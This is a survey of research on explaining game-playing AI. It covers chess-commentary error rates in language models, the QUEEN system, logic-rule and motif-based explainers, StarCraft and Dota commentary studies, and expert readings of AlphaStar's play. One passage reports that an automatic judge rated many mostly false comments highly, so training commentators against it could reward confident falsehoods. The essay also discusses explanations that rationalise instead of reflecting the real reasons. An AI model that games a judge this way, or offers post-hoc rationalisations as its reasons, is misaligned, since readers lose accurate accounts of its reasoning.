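In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often newer language models make chess errors when explaining moves. They had models explain 325 moves to an intermediate player, then split each comment into small claims. One comment described a queen on e4 as centralised, attacking a bishop on b4 and ready to enter along the e-file. The queen was centralised, but it did not attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocked the file. A language model checked such claims using software that can list attacks, play out moves and query Stockfish.

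For 125 of the moves, Hebbar and colleagues also had a list of the main ideas in an expert's annotation. The last column shows how many of these ideas the comments covered.

| Model | False claims, no tools | False claims, with tools | Expert ideas covered, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 60.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.0% |
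| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 57.2% |

The true error rates may be somewhat higher, because the judge missed 21 per cent of 29 errors that four players had all identified with high confidence. However, it also rejected some valid claims.

Tools helped most with judging whether a move was good or bad. Of 265 moves that were clearly good or clearly bad, 41 were bad. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, only 5 of which were bad. With tools, it criticised all 41 bad moves and two good ones. Hebbar and colleagues point out that this shows the model can use an engine's evaluation, not that it has become better at evaluating chess. Even with the engine's help, most models still missed around 40 per cent or more of the experts' ideas.

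The study also tested the automatic judge that Kim and colleagues had built, a language model that scores comments using the engine's evaluation as a hint. It gave a relevance score of 4 or more out of 5 to about 40 per cent of 264 comments in which at least half the claims were false. Kim and colleagues had suggested training future commentators to maximise this judge's scores, which might well have led them to make false claims confidently.

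Checking claims against the board is a clear improvement on this, but it does not test faithfulness. A comment could contain no false claims, cover every idea in the expert's annotation and judge the move correctly, even if none of its reasons influenced Stockfish's choice.

### A program that explains its own moves

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents QUEEN, which, unlike the systems above, chooses the moves it explains. It is among the strongest systems of this kind published in 2026. QUEEN connects a Leela network to a small general-purpose language model through added layers, which give the language model access to Leela's activations as it generates text.

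Bhaskar and colleagues first trained these connecting layers on questions with checkable answers, such as which pieces can give check, or what stands on the fourth rank after a given sequence of moves. They then showed the model sample explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol. After that, the model improved on its own explanations, much as AlphaZero's network learns from its search. QUEEN analysed the positions after its most promising moves, and these analyses were combined into an explanation of the original position, including why the other moves were worse. The model then trained on this explanation.

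QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 in fast games on Lichess. QUEEN also solved more tactical puzzles without a mistake than any model it was compared with.

Bhaskar and colleagues judge an explanation by its accuracy, by whether the predicted moves support it, and by its coherence. They measure accuracy by playing strength, so a strong move with a false explanation would still score well on accuracy. They use the puzzles to test whether the predicted moves support the explanation, and they have other language models rate its coherence.

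There is more reason to expect faithful explanations from QUEEN than from a separate commentator, because the same system produces the move and the reasons. But in the example that Bhaskar and colleagues print, the text names the best move, a pawn promotion, before it gives the reasons. A language model writes from left to right, so the later reasons can't have caused it to name that move, though they may still describe something the network had already computed. Researchers could test this by editing the analysis partway through and checking whether QUEEN's final recommendation changes. If it recommended the same move whatever the analysis contained, the analysis would be a rationalisation.

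### Tactics as logical rules

A program that plays by explicit rules avoids this problem, because the rule that produced the move is the reason for it. *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* (Krishnan and Martens, 2022) tried this with seven patterns, such as the fork, in which one piece attacks two targets at once. The patterns came from PAL, a 1992 system that uses inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that covers all the positive examples of a concept and none of the negative ones. Each pattern became a rule that matches certain positions and proposes moves. The fork rule proposes a move if the piece will then attack both the enemy king and another piece.

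They score a rule by its coverage, the share of positions it matches, and its divergence, which measures how much worse its moves are than an engine's choice:

$$\text{Divergence}=\frac{1}{|P_m|}\sum_{p\in P_m}\sum_{i}\frac{\left|e(m^{*},p)-e(m_i,p)\right|}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

$P_m$ is the set of matching positions, $m^{*}$ is the engine's preferred move, $m_i$ is the rule's $i$-th proposal, and $e$ is the engine's evaluation. Suppose a rule proposes two moves in a position, the first 20 hundredths of a pawn worse than the engine's choice and the second 300 worse. The position contributes 20/1 + 300/1.58, or about 209, and lower values are better.

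Krishnan and Martens applied the rules to 325,830 positions from online games, allowing at most three proposals per position. Their benchmarks were Stockfish 14 and a version of Maia that plays at about beginner level. Maia is a network trained to imitate human players. Both engines searched only one move ahead.

| Rule | Coverage | Divergence from Stockfish | Divergence from Maia |
|---|---|---|---|
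| Threat | 0.96 | 379 | 9.2 |
| Check | 0.45 | 549 | 4.0 |
| Fork | 0.32 | 676 | 4.7 |
| Discovered check | about 0 | 339 | 18.6 |
| Discovered threat | 0.96 | 376 | 1.2 |
| Skewer | 0.22 | 748 | 5.4 |
| Pin | 0.79 | 526 | 4.9 |
| Random legal moves | 1 | 328 | 8.3 |

Every rule did worse than random moves by Stockfish's evaluation, probably because the rules ignore everything outside the pattern. For example, a queen can fork the king and a rook from a square where a pawn will take it. Five of the seven rules were closer to Maia than random moves were, and Krishnan and Martens conclude that the rules resemble a beginner's play. This is weak evidence, because the formula adds up the errors of all the proposals, so a rule that proposes one move has an advantage over one that proposes three.

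These rules are clearer, but a program that follows them plays much weaker chess. It looks only one move ahead, so it misses a fork that first needs a capture to lure a rook onto the right square. If no rule matches, the program has no move, and if several match, it has no way to choose between them. Most of what a strong engine does is weigh one consideration against another. Krishnan and Martens also did not test whether people find the rules easy to understand or learn.

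In a second paper, *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues had the computer find the rules itself. They gave a newer logic-learning system 1,297 moves played by beginners as examples the rules should cover, along with moves they should avoid. On 100 further positions, the learned rules' moves were closer to the beginners' moves than random moves were, as measured by Stockfish's evaluations. The researchers also generated short programs with loops and conditions for Karel, a simple grid world used to teach programming. These programs matched or beat an earlier method on five of six tasks, but the researchers have not shown that such programs can play chess.

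The same method could learn rules from an engine's moves instead of a beginner's. But a rule that reproduces an engine's move, like a comment about the move, may not reflect how the engine chose it.

### Turning rules back into sentences

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) combines rules with language in a method called BinProp. A language model proposes motifs, which are short programs that return true or false for a position, such as "the player to move is ahead in material". BinProp keeps a motif if it is true more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. The player to move is ahead in material in 61.5 per cent of the winning positions and 5.5 per cent of the losing ones.

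To explain why Stockfish prefers one move to another, BinProp compares quiet positions that arise several moves after each. It picks generally useful motifs that separate the two groups, and a language model puts them into words. The comment therefore contrasts the two moves, and it can draw on consequences that aren't visible on the current board.

Press and Golubev test the chosen motifs on 24 new positions. Eight follow the better move, eight follow the worse one, and eight follow the better move but include a later mistake that loses the advantage. A motif's score is its accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. The last group lowers the scores of motifs that describe only superficial differences. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the first two groups perfectly, but it will still be true after White has lost the advantage.

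Eight language models averaged between 0.03 and 0.17 when asked directly for motifs, and between 0.17 and 0.30 with BinProp. The improvement is large, but the scores are still poor. Random answers would average about 0.35, because the lowest of three groups of eight would usually fall somewhat below one half. Many real motifs score near zero because they hold in nearly every position that can arise from the same start.

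Fifteen titled players then chose between explanations from BinProp and from direct prompting. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices, but the confidence interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9 per cent, so the result is consistent with no preference. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63 per cent of the time. Press and Golubev state that their score measures how well an idea separates good positions from bad ones, not whether it reproduces the engine's reasoning.

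## How commentators explain StarCraft, and what other viewers look for

The chess programs comment on one move at a time, and readers can study the position for as long as they like, but a StarCraft II game continues while someone explains it. Each player starts with a base and workers who gather resources, then spends those resources on more workers, buildings, military units, or new bases, called expansions, which bring in resources faster. A player who builds an expansion has less to spend on an army, so an opponent who notices in time can attack before it has returned the resources spent on it. But the fog of war hides the opponent's base, so players have to send scouts to see what is there. Professionals regularly perform several hundred actions a minute, and a spectator can follow only a fraction of them.

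Researchers at Oregon State University began studying how people explain such games long before any program could play StarCraft at a professional level.

### Experts who explained their own play

For *Explaining how to play real-time strategy games* (2010), Metoyer, Stumpf and colleagues paired five experienced players of Wargus, a strategy game equivalent to Warcraft II, with five novices. The experienced players had more than 20 hours of practice and the novices less than two. Each experienced player played two short games against the computer and explained what he was doing, while the novice watched and asked about anything unclear. The researchers wanted to design tools that let ordinary players annotate games for machine-learning programs, so they needed to know what players mention and how they say it.

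They cut the transcripts into short units, often a single clause, and sorted each by its role in the explanation. Most of the units missing from this table were about the game's controls.

| Role | Share of units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | 34.6% | Farms supply food |
| Instruction | 12.1% | Build a farm |
| Dependency | 11.7% | Archers require wood |
| Question | 9.2% | Is the gap in the trees wide enough? |
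| Goal | 7.9% | Keep the enemy away from our archers |
| Past event | 7.6% | They had archers and I didn't |
| Mistake | 1.9% | I should have built archers earlier |

The experienced players seldom stated a goal, although they summarised their strategies clearly in a questionnaire afterwards. During play they mostly pointed out what to notice and brought up parts of the strategy as situations arose, even in the second game. They were also fairly concrete, as 28.9 per cent of all the units mentioned a quantity, 19.5 per cent time and 11.4 per cent space.

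Novices were especially likely to ask a question after an instruction. The next unit was a fact 44.9 per cent of the time and a goal only 1.9 per cent of the time. A novice who asked about an instruction to build a farm might therefore learn that farms supply food, but probably not how the player planned to use the army the food would support.

These players were explaining their own decisions, so they could report intentions that an outsider would have to guess. Metoyer and colleagues did not test whether the novices could then predict a player's next action or play better. Five pairs are also too few to show how players in general explain their decisions.

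### What professional commentators talk about

Shoutcasters are professional commentators who explain competitive video games live as other people play them. Dodge and colleagues analysed one game from each of 10 professional StarCraft II matches from 2016 and 2017. Sixteen shoutcasters commented on these games in pairs. After removing jokes and other remarks that explained nothing about the game, the researchers had 1,024 explanations.

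Dodge and colleagues classified each explanation by the question it implicitly answered. They used types from Brian Lim and Anind Dey, who had studied what people want to know about context-aware systems, which act on information such as the date or the user's calendar. These types include what a system did, why it did it, and why it didn't do something else. Dodge and colleagues added a type for judgements of how good an action was. One explanation could answer several questions, so the counts add up to more than 1,024.

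| Question answered | Count | Share of explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 595 | 58% | The flying units are moving forward |
| What could happen | 376 | 37% | He is going to chase those transports away |
| How to | 233 | 23% | He should counter-attack at once |
| Judgement | 112 | 11% | That was a very good shot |
| Why | 27 | 3% | It let him hold his fourth base and build stronger units |
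| Why not | 6 | 1% | The worker left long ago, so we knew no early rush was coming |

The researchers had expected more answers to "why", because it was the most common question in Lim and Dey's work, where about 48 of 250 participants asked it. That figure is hard to compare directly with the 3 per cent, because it counts people who asked about one kind of system, while the 3 per cent counts remarks about another. Still, the pattern was much the same for all ten pairs of commentators.

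Some of the 33 answers to "why" and "why not" don't give a player's reasons either. The "why" example in the table describes what an earlier success made possible, which may not be what the player had in mind at the time. The "why not" example gives the commentators' evidence that no rush was coming, but doesn't explain why the player decided against one.

### Why so few answers to "why"

Dodge and colleagues suggest that the audience may not have needed reasons. People who seek out recordings of professional tournaments probably know the game well, and they have little to ask about if the play matches their expectations.

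They also suggest that reasons take too long to explain. Commentators interrupted themselves and each other to keep up with new events, and a listener who is still thinking about an earlier event may miss the current one. An answer to "why" also has to connect two moments. In one game, the commentators said that Snute had seen two of his opponent's flying units and so was going to build air defences. They had to remember what he had scouted and link it to what he would do next.

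The researchers think that commentators often describe what is happening and add what could happen, which takes less effort than explaining causes. In an example from the journal version of the study, by Penney and colleagues, the commentators report that marines are moving on to kill a player's workers, then say that they need to see some units from him. They don't say why, but a knowledgeable listener can work out that any reinforcements would be there to protect the workers.

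General advice can serve the same purpose. One pair of commentators said that a player with four enemy units on his side of the map must make more cheap fighting units, and so fewer workers. This implies an answer to "why isn't he making more workers?", and they did not have to recall anything from earlier in the game to give it.

The substitute works only if the listener knows enough to make the missing connection. A beginner who hears that marines are attacking and that units are needed may not connect the two. An expert will connect them, but may assume a reason the player never had, and nothing in the commentary would correct the mistake. This mistake is more likely with a trained agent, which may have sent the units for a reason no human player would think of.

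Commentators also convey strategy through adjectives. When they call a player's third base "really quick", an informed viewer understands that the player is investing in the economy at the expense of the army. They usually gave exact numbers for workers (46 times, against 12 vague mentions) but often just said "a lot" for cheap soldiers, since one more makes little difference. An automatic explainer could easily copy this habit to leave out detail that viewers don't need.

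### Foraging for information

Dodge and colleagues used information foraging theory to describe how commentators find what they talk about. The theory compares a person looking for information to an animal looking for food. The information is the prey, and it lies in patches, such as a menu or a region of the map. Cues, such as a link or a moving dot, suggest what another patch contains. The person uses them to estimate how valuable that patch is and how much effort it would take to get there, and moves when that seems more worthwhile than staying. These estimates can be wrong, because the person hasn't seen the other patch yet.

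In StarCraft, the patches include a small overview map and several tabs that the viewer can open over the main picture. The commentators nearly always kept the production tab open, which lists what each player is building. They often opened the units tab, which lists what each player already has, when two armies came close to each other. Signs of combat prompted 30 of the 51 visits to the units tab. However, three of the ten pairs of commentators made 43 of the 51 visits, so the habit was less widespread than the total suggests.

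Commentators can normally see the whole map, but they can also limit the display to what one player sees. All ten pairs did this at least once, 36 times in total, and in 29 cases they were checking what a player had learned from scouting. Limiting the display helps them avoid judging a decision by information the player didn't have.

Commentators looked at performance measures, such as income or units lost, only 18 times in ten games, often just after a fight. Dodge and colleagues conclude that an explainer should prioritize what an agent is doing and what it can see. That seems right for someone following a game, but their intended user is deciding whether to rely on an agent, and may well need the performance figures that commentators rarely check.

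Even professional commentators can't watch everything. While one pair had the camera on a fight at one player's base, the other player lost a base in a second fight. The commentators noticed only afterwards and had to work out what had happened.

### Twenty players and a pretend AI

In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2018), Penney, Dodge and colleagues studied people who want explanations rather than people who give them. They recruited 20 students who had played StarCraft, none of them studying computer science, and had them work in pairs to understand a 16-minute replay. The researchers told the students that one of the two players was an AI. That player was actually ByuL, a human professional, because the researchers could not find a StarCraft program that played well enough at the time.

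The participants generally believed the story. One said that the player must have been programmed to repeat certain actions, and another thought that the AI was trying to act like a human. Each pair could pause, rewind and move around the map. They took about 34 minutes on average, twice the length of the replay, with times ranging from 21 to 61 minutes.

The researchers recorded 202 questions the participants asked aloud and sorted them into the same types as the commentators' explanations. The percentages below are shares of all the labels in each study.

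| Question | Asked by players | Answered by commentators |
|---|---|---|
| What | 73% | 44% |
| What could happen | 8% | 28% |
| How to | 4% | 17% |
| Judgement | 4% | 8% |
| Why | 7% | 2% |
| Why not | 3% | less than 1% |

Many of the "what" questions were requests to identify a unit or an action, and a label on the screen could have answered them. Others were about how many units a player had or when a player had started a building.

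Penney and colleagues emphasise that commentators mostly answer the "what" questions that viewers mostly ask. But "why" and "why not" made up about four times as large a share of the players' questions as of the commentators' answers. The players could have wanted to ask "why" even more often, since they were talking to each other, and a partner who may be able to identify a unit has no way of knowing why an AI did something. Penney and colleagues acknowledge that players may have held back questions they did not expect their partner to answer.

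Two of the pairs asked 140 of the 202 questions, and one of those pairs asked 13 of the 21 that began with "why" or "why not". Because so few people asked most of the questions, the percentages are rough.

Knowing when people asked "why" may be more useful than knowing how often they asked. About half of these questions came after something unexpected, such as a large army standing idle in a corner of the map. Two of the pairs that asked no "why" questions said the play looked standard. Penney and colleagues suggest that an explainer could compare an agent's play with the usual human build orders and give reasons when the two differ.

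### Missed bases and forgotten scouts

The participants also had to write down key decision points, which the researchers defined as events critical to the outcome. They marked 228, some in more than one category.

| Category | Decision points |
|---|---|
| Building | 114 |
| of which expansions | 52 |
| Fighting | 98 |
| Moving units | 26 |
| Scouting | 23 |

The players built new bases, or expansions, at eight points in the replay. Eight of the ten pairs marked at least three expansions, so they evidently thought them important, but only one pair marked all eight. The researchers found nine cases in which something else drew a pair's attention away from an expansion. In eight of these, it was a fight or units that looked ready for one. One pair missed the last expansion, at 13 minutes 45 seconds, while following groups of soldiers that turned out not to matter. Participants missed expansions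 even 90 seconds into the game, when there were only 13 objects to look at.

Participants overlooked scouting even more. They marked scouting decisions in the first few minutes, but rarely after the fighting began at around five minutes, although both players kept scouting. One participant had called good scouting "critical". In the theory's terms, fights have such a strong scent that people follow them instead of information they value more.

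A missing mark does not prove that a pair overlooked the event. Participants were looking for decisions that determined the outcome, and an expansion two minutes before the end may not have seemed like one. Some pairs kept talking about what the agent could see but didn't write it down.

Two professional commentators who had covered the same game made 18 remarks about scouting, mostly after the fighting had started. At about 12 minutes, they switched to the view of the player labelled as human and pointed out that he could see almost nothing. The comparison favours the commentators, because the researchers counted all their remarks on scouting but only the scouting decisions that participants judged to be key. It still suggests that experience helps people keep track of scouting during a fight. The commentators and some participants also agreed, for example, that the supposed AI had fallen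 behind on upgrades.

### How the two groups used the display

The commentators and players had nearly the same tools, but only the players could pause and rewind. The table leaves out the overview map, which both groups used too often to count.

| Part of the display | Commentators, 112 uses | Players, 62 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Units tab | 46% | 21% |
| One player's view | 32% | 24% |
| Performance measures | 16% | 19% |
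| Upgrades and structures tabs | 6% | 11% |
| Production tab | always open | 18% |
| All tabs closed | none | 6% |

Penney and colleagues stress how similar the two groups were, and both favoured the same few parts of the display. The main difference is the production tab, which only three pairs of players kept open throughout. The others mostly left open whichever tab they had last looked at. With the production tab closed, a player must search the map for new buildings, and one pair made seven moves to find out whether one side was building anything new. The tab also lists a new base as soon as its construction starts, so keeping it open might have helped players notice some of the expansions they missed.

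In earlier foraging research, programmers tracing a fault had few leads at a time, but each could take many steps to follow. The StarCraft players could answer most questions in a few clicks, but they had dozens to choose from and many soon expired. Asked why they had looked at something, players said 46 per cent of the time that they were just monitoring the game, and 21 per cent of the time that they were updating information that might be out of date. Some coped by ignoring most events, while others kept rewinding, which gave them more to remember. Penney and colleagues suggest that an explainer could recommend what to look at next, or keep a list of events to return to after a fight.

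### Short and long explanations for viewers

Dodge and colleagues could not tell whether viewers of live games don't need reasons, can't absorb them, or would like them if commentators had time to give them. In *Wait, But Why?*, Robertson, Kokkinakis and colleagues (2021) tried to find out using Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five players fight over a fixed map.

In one experiment, 111 Dota 2 players watched the first ten minutes of a professional broadcast with its commentary. One group saw only the broadcast. The other two also had a map beside the video, where markers appeared for 12 events and opened a short text when clicked. For one group, each text summarised what had happened in about 22 words, and for the other, it explained why in about 75. People wrote all the texts, and three expert players supplied the reasons, so the experiment tested a format that a program might use,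 not a program's own explanations.

Afterwards, the viewers rated their mental effort from 1 to 9 and answered seven multiple-choice questions about the game.

| Group | Correct answers out of 7 | Mental effort |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast only | 3.78 | 5.10 |
| With "what" texts | 5.03 | 5.65 |
| With "why" texts | 4.64 | 6.20 |

Only two of the differences were statistically significant. Compared with the group with no texts, the group with "what" texts remembered more and the group with "why" texts reported more effort. Robertson and colleagues conclude that informed viewers benefit from explanations but can't process reasons during a live game.

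The first half of this conclusion has better support than the second. The group given "why" texts did not score significantly lower than the group given "what" texts, and it averaged higher than the group given no texts. The "why" texts were also more than three times as long as the "what" texts, so length alone could explain the extra effort. A fairer test would compare reasons and summaries that are both 22 words long.

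For all seven questions, viewers had to identify the player at the centre of an event, such as who made the first kill. The researchers chose such questions because only one group had received reasons. The test therefore could not show whether the reasons served their purpose of helping viewers understand or predict what players do. Every question also concerned an event that the texts had covered, so the "what" group may have benefited mainly from a second chance to read the player's name.

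The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or clicked on fewer than half of the markers. The second rule applied only to the groups with markers, so the viewers left in those groups may have been more attentive to begin with. However, the "what" group scored highest despite having the lowest average playing skill.

Robertson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Lim, Dey and Daniel Avrahami, in which people who received "why" answers predicted a system's output better than people who received other kinds of explanation. This is a reason to keep "why" answers, although the participants did not have to follow a fast game at the same time. Robertson and colleagues therefore suggest offering reasons when the action slows down.

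### Is commentary a good model for an explainer?

Penney and colleagues propose professional commentators as possible "gold standards" for an automatic explainer, mainly because tournaments pay them to tell audiences what they want to know. But tournaments also pay them to entertain, which affects what they choose to talk about. Dodge and colleagues could remove the jokes from their transcripts but not this effect. About 40 per cent of the explanations mention fighting, which also distracted the participants from scouting and expansions. An explainer that copied this emphasis could fail to inform viewers about the events they already tend to miss.

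Commentators on a live game also can't pause it. If they leave out reasons because they have no time, the omission is weak evidence of what a viewer of a replay would want. The participants in the paired study paused and rewound as they liked, and an explainer could answer questions during those pauses. A program can also store what a scout saw three minutes earlier, so linking two moments need not be as hard for it as for a commentator.

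The most serious difficulty is that commentators explain other people's decisions from the outside. When a commentator says that a player "knows he can't fight" his opponent head-on, the commentator is guessing what the player believes. The guess may often be right, because the two have learned the game in similar ways. The same guess about an agent would be a rationalisation. A program trained on commentary would produce more of these, as the chess programs trained on forum comments did. Explainers that ignore an agent's internal workings have the same weakness, and Dodge and colleagues see the commentators' position as especially relevant to them. The same team later studied how commentators coped with a real agent, AlphaStar.

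None of these studies tested whether commentary helps an audience predict what a player will do. They also did not report how often the commentators' own predictions came true, although 376 of the explanations describe what a player could do or what would happen next. Checking these explanations against the rest of each game would show how well professional commentators understand the players, and the same check would work for commentary on an agent.

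Commentators offer a good deal of practical knowledge about presentation. They keep current actions in view, check what each player can see, save evaluations for the end of a fight and use very few words. An explainer could adopt all these practices but take its reasons from another source, such as the agent's own value estimates or a causal graph of the game.

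## AlphaStar as judged by commentators and a beaten professional

Commentators found AlphaStar's play harder to interpret than a human professional's. It had learned largely by playing other programs, and it kept winning with habits that professionals considered mistakes.

### Imitation, then a league

AlphaStar's network receives a list of units with their properties and outputs an action. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) puts the average number of legal actions at about $10^{26}$ per step, far too many for an agent to find a good strategy by trying actions at random. DeepMind therefore began by training the network to imitate human play. The resulting agent beat the game's built-in opponent at its "Elite" level in 95 per cent of games.

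DeepMind then created a league in which agents played one another and learned from the results. New agents branched off from existing ones, and frozen copies of the older ones stayed in the league, so a new agent still had to beat the earlier strategies. One agent's goal might be to beat a particular rival, while another's might be to beat many rivals and build more of a certain unit. At first the agents favoured risky early attacks, but they later dropped these for strategies such as putting extra workers on a base, or sacrificing two Oracles (flying units that are good at killing workers) to disrupt the opponent's economy.

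The league ran for 14 days, and each agent got up to 200 years of play. DeepMind then chose the mixture of league agents that was hardest to exploit and drew its players from it. "AlphaStar" was therefore several agents, and a human opponent faced a different one in each game of a match.

AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 on 12 December 2018 and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 a week later. Both matches used only the Protoss, one of the game's three races. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* points out that MaNa specialises in Protoss, but TLO usually plays a different race. DeepMind kept the results secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019. According to Blizzard's *Watch the DeepMind*, the commentators were Artosis and RotterdaM.

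MaNa also won an exhibition match against a new prototype. The agents that had beaten him received information about every visible unit on the map at once, but the prototype had to move a camera, as people do. It had trained for only seven days.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a later post subtitled *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, reports on the version that played anonymously on the official game server that year. This version used a camera, could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, and played all three races. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, and ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. To train it, DeepMind had added "exploiters", agents meant to expose the main agents' weaknesses, to the training league.

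### What DeepMind put on the screen

DeepMind published a visualisation of AlphaStar's entire second game against MaNa. It showed the network's input, its internal activity, the predicted outcome, and some of the actions under consideration, such as where to click and what to build. It also showed MaNa's view of the game, which the agent could not see.

The predicted outcome is the most useful part for a spectator. If it drops when a raid kills five workers, the network predicts a worse result because of the raid, while little change means it predicts the agent will do about as well without them. The considered builds could show whether a decision was close and give viewers alternatives to ask about. Both outputs come from the agent, so they are better evidence than a commentator's guess.

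The display still left out the agent's reasons. A viewer could learn that the agent preferred another worker to a new base, but not what it expected to gain. The display gave one prediction for the whole situation, not one for each alternative. Chess programs can show the line of play their search expects, but DeepMind's description of AlphaStar includes no such search. The picture of the network's activity was the least informative part, because the display didn't explain what any of it represented.

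### Two commentators and one player

Penney and colleagues had earlier presented a human professional as an AI, but this time they studied a real one, AlphaStar. They used the live commentary by Artosis and RotterdaM, a later review of the replays by Artosis, and another by MaNa. Of the 11 games in the two matches and the exhibition, the live commentary covers six, Artosis's review seven and MaNa's six. The reviewers could pause and rewind, but on average they spent only about a quarter longer than the games lasted.

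This is a small study, with two commentators and one player. The researchers worked from public videos, so they could not ask the experts to explain a remark or predict AlphaStar's next action. They also concentrated on behaviour that the experts found odd, so the examples can't show how often the experts understood AlphaStar without difficulty. None of the quoted remarks refers to DeepMind's visualisation.

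### The missing wall

In a game between two Protoss players, each normally builds a partial wall of buildings across the entrance to their base to keep out Adepts, mobile units that can run in early and kill workers. AlphaStar usually left the entrance open. This surprised the commentators, who said that very few European Protoss players would do it and pointed out that TLO was making two Adepts at that moment.

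In MaNa's third game, AlphaStar built a wall, though he had seen none in the previous two. MaNa found this more confusing than the open entrances and complained, "I don't see any tendencies."

The commentators were never persuaded that leaving the entrance open was a good idea. They conceded that a player might get away with it, but only if completely certain of being able to counter the first two Adepts. When they discussed the wall, they speculated that AlphaStar might have learned to build one because one agent in the league attacked with Adepts and its rival discovered that a wall stops them.

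That is a plausible story about the league, but the agents first learned from human games, in which walls are common, so an agent that builds a wall may have kept a habit it copied. It is also unclear which game prompted the idea. Penney and colleagues print nearly the same remark twice, once under MaNa's third game and once under the exhibition match, where they describe the agent as the longest-trained one. DeepMind instead describes that agent as a prototype with seven days of training, so the wall is not evidence that agents learn to build walls with enough training.

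Penney and colleagues note that a wall is good only if the opponent makes particular choices. An explanation of why the agent didn't build a wall would therefore have to include what it expected its opponent to do.

### Walking up ramps

Bases often stand on high ground at the top of a narrow ramp, and an army at the bottom can't see what is waiting above. The defender may have a Sentry, a unit that can temporarily block a patch of ground. If it blocks the ramp when half the attackers have gone up, the defender can fight that half without facing the rest. Human players therefore avoid ramps, and the commentators called AlphaStar's willingness to climb them very risky.

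Commentators' judgements became more favourable when AlphaStar won games by attacking up a ramp. In MaNa's first game, AlphaStar had scouted his four unit-producing buildings. MaNa said that any human who had seen them would have expected a Sentry, a unit that can block a ramp, and stayed away. But he had forgotten to upgrade one of the buildings and had no Sentry ready, so AlphaStar walked up the ramp and won. In the fifth game, a Sentry did block a ramp and cut off part of AlphaStar's army.

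After reviewing the games, Artosis concluded that AlphaStar made most of its mistakes around ramps and Sentries. He added that it had also won games with the same moves, and that people may be too cautious around ramps because they remember being punished on them.

One habit can easily be both a strength and a weakness. Suppose an attack up the ramp wins 70 per cent of the time if there is no Sentry and 20 per cent if there is one, while waiting wins 50 per cent. If $q$ is the probability that there is no Sentry, attacking is better when

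$$0.7q+0.2(1-q)>0.5,\qquad\text{that is, when } q>0.6$$

An agent that correctly estimates $q$ at 0.8 should attack every time. It will win 60 per cent of these games, but in one game out of five it will run into a Sentry and look reckless. A viewer who sees only a few attacks can't tell whether the agent estimated the risk well or never learned to account for Sentries. Perhaps the agents in the league seldom built Sentries, in which case climbing was usually right in training and became a weakness against people. Counting the Sentries in the league's games would help to test this.

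### A pylon in MaNa's base

The strangest episode came in MaNa's fifth game. AlphaStar built a shield battery, a structure that restores its units, in a forward position to support an attack. It also tried to take one of MaNa's gas sources. When he prevented this, it built a pylon, a cheap support structure, inside his base.

MaNa laughed at the pylon and zoomed in on it. Artosis also laughed at first and called it "about as worthless as anything could ever be". After about eight minutes of watching and analysis, he called it a worthwhile sacrifice. He thought it had distracted MaNa's units, which would otherwise have gone down to look around and might have found the forward battery.

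Artosis had identified a useful effect the pylon may have had, but this doesn't establish that AlphaStar built it for that purpose. The agent might have put a pylon there whether or not it had a battery to protect. DeepMind could have checked by running the agent from the same point without the battery to see whether it still built the pylon.

MaNa explained the episode differently. He was losing the match 4–0, and during the game he assumed that such a successful opponent must have a "master plan". He seems to be describing a belief he had since given up, although Penney and colleagues take him to be crediting AlphaStar with such a plan. He called the game his most misjudged in a while, said AlphaStar's play had made no sense to him, and thought he should have won. If he had given up that belief, his respect for AlphaStar's record may have helped it win with a poor attack.

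The experts never came to respect another odd behaviour. In one game, MaNa attacked with a single transport ship, and several times AlphaStar brought its whole army home across the map to deal with it. Artosis said the agent had no idea what to do. This judgement is better supported than the one about the pylon, because the same cause repeatedly produced the same response. An opponent could also use it to keep the army busy, even without knowing why the agent reacted this way.

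### Too many workers

Professionals usually put 16 workers on the minerals at each base. Beyond that, workers get in one another's way and each new one adds little. The game's display shows 16 as the target and turns the number red when a player exceeds it. AlphaStar usually had 20 or more workers in its main base. The experts changed their minds about these extra workers more than about anything else.

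| Game | Workers on minerals | Judgement at the time |
|---|---|---|
| TLO, game 3 | AlphaStar, 27 | The gain is too small to bother with, then "a pretty big advantage" |
| MaNa, game 1 | AlphaStar, 21 | A funny habit, though the economy is "not actually that bad" |
| MaNa, game 4 | AlphaStar, up to 24 | The extra workers make up for losses, but more than 24 is pointless |
| Exhibition | MaNa, 21 | Perhaps all professionals have been making too few |

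AlphaStar's repeated wins and the income figures helped change the commentators' view. In TLO's third game, AlphaStar was earning about 1,800 minerals to TLO's 1,550. MaNa then adopted the habit himself, and said before the exhibition that he had learned something from his defeats.

Artosis began his review with a list of questions, including why the extra workers might be good or bad. He checked the income display throughout and found AlphaStar ahead in every game. He suggested two reasons for building the extra workers. They make raids less damaging, because losing five to an Oracle hardly matters, and they can move to a new base as soon as it opens, as was common in the original StarCraft.

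The income figures are weaker evidence than they look, because 24 workers would be expected to bring in more than 17, as Artosis himself said. Workers also cost minerals, and nobody compared the extra workers with an army or a second base to see which would have helped AlphaStar more.

DeepMind's account of training is better evidence that the habit helped the agents. As the early attacks disappeared, the strategies that replaced them included adding extra workers to a base and sending Oracles to disrupt an opponent's workers. The Oracle raids fit the idea that spare workers were protection, but they don't rule out the second reason, and an agent may have gained from both.

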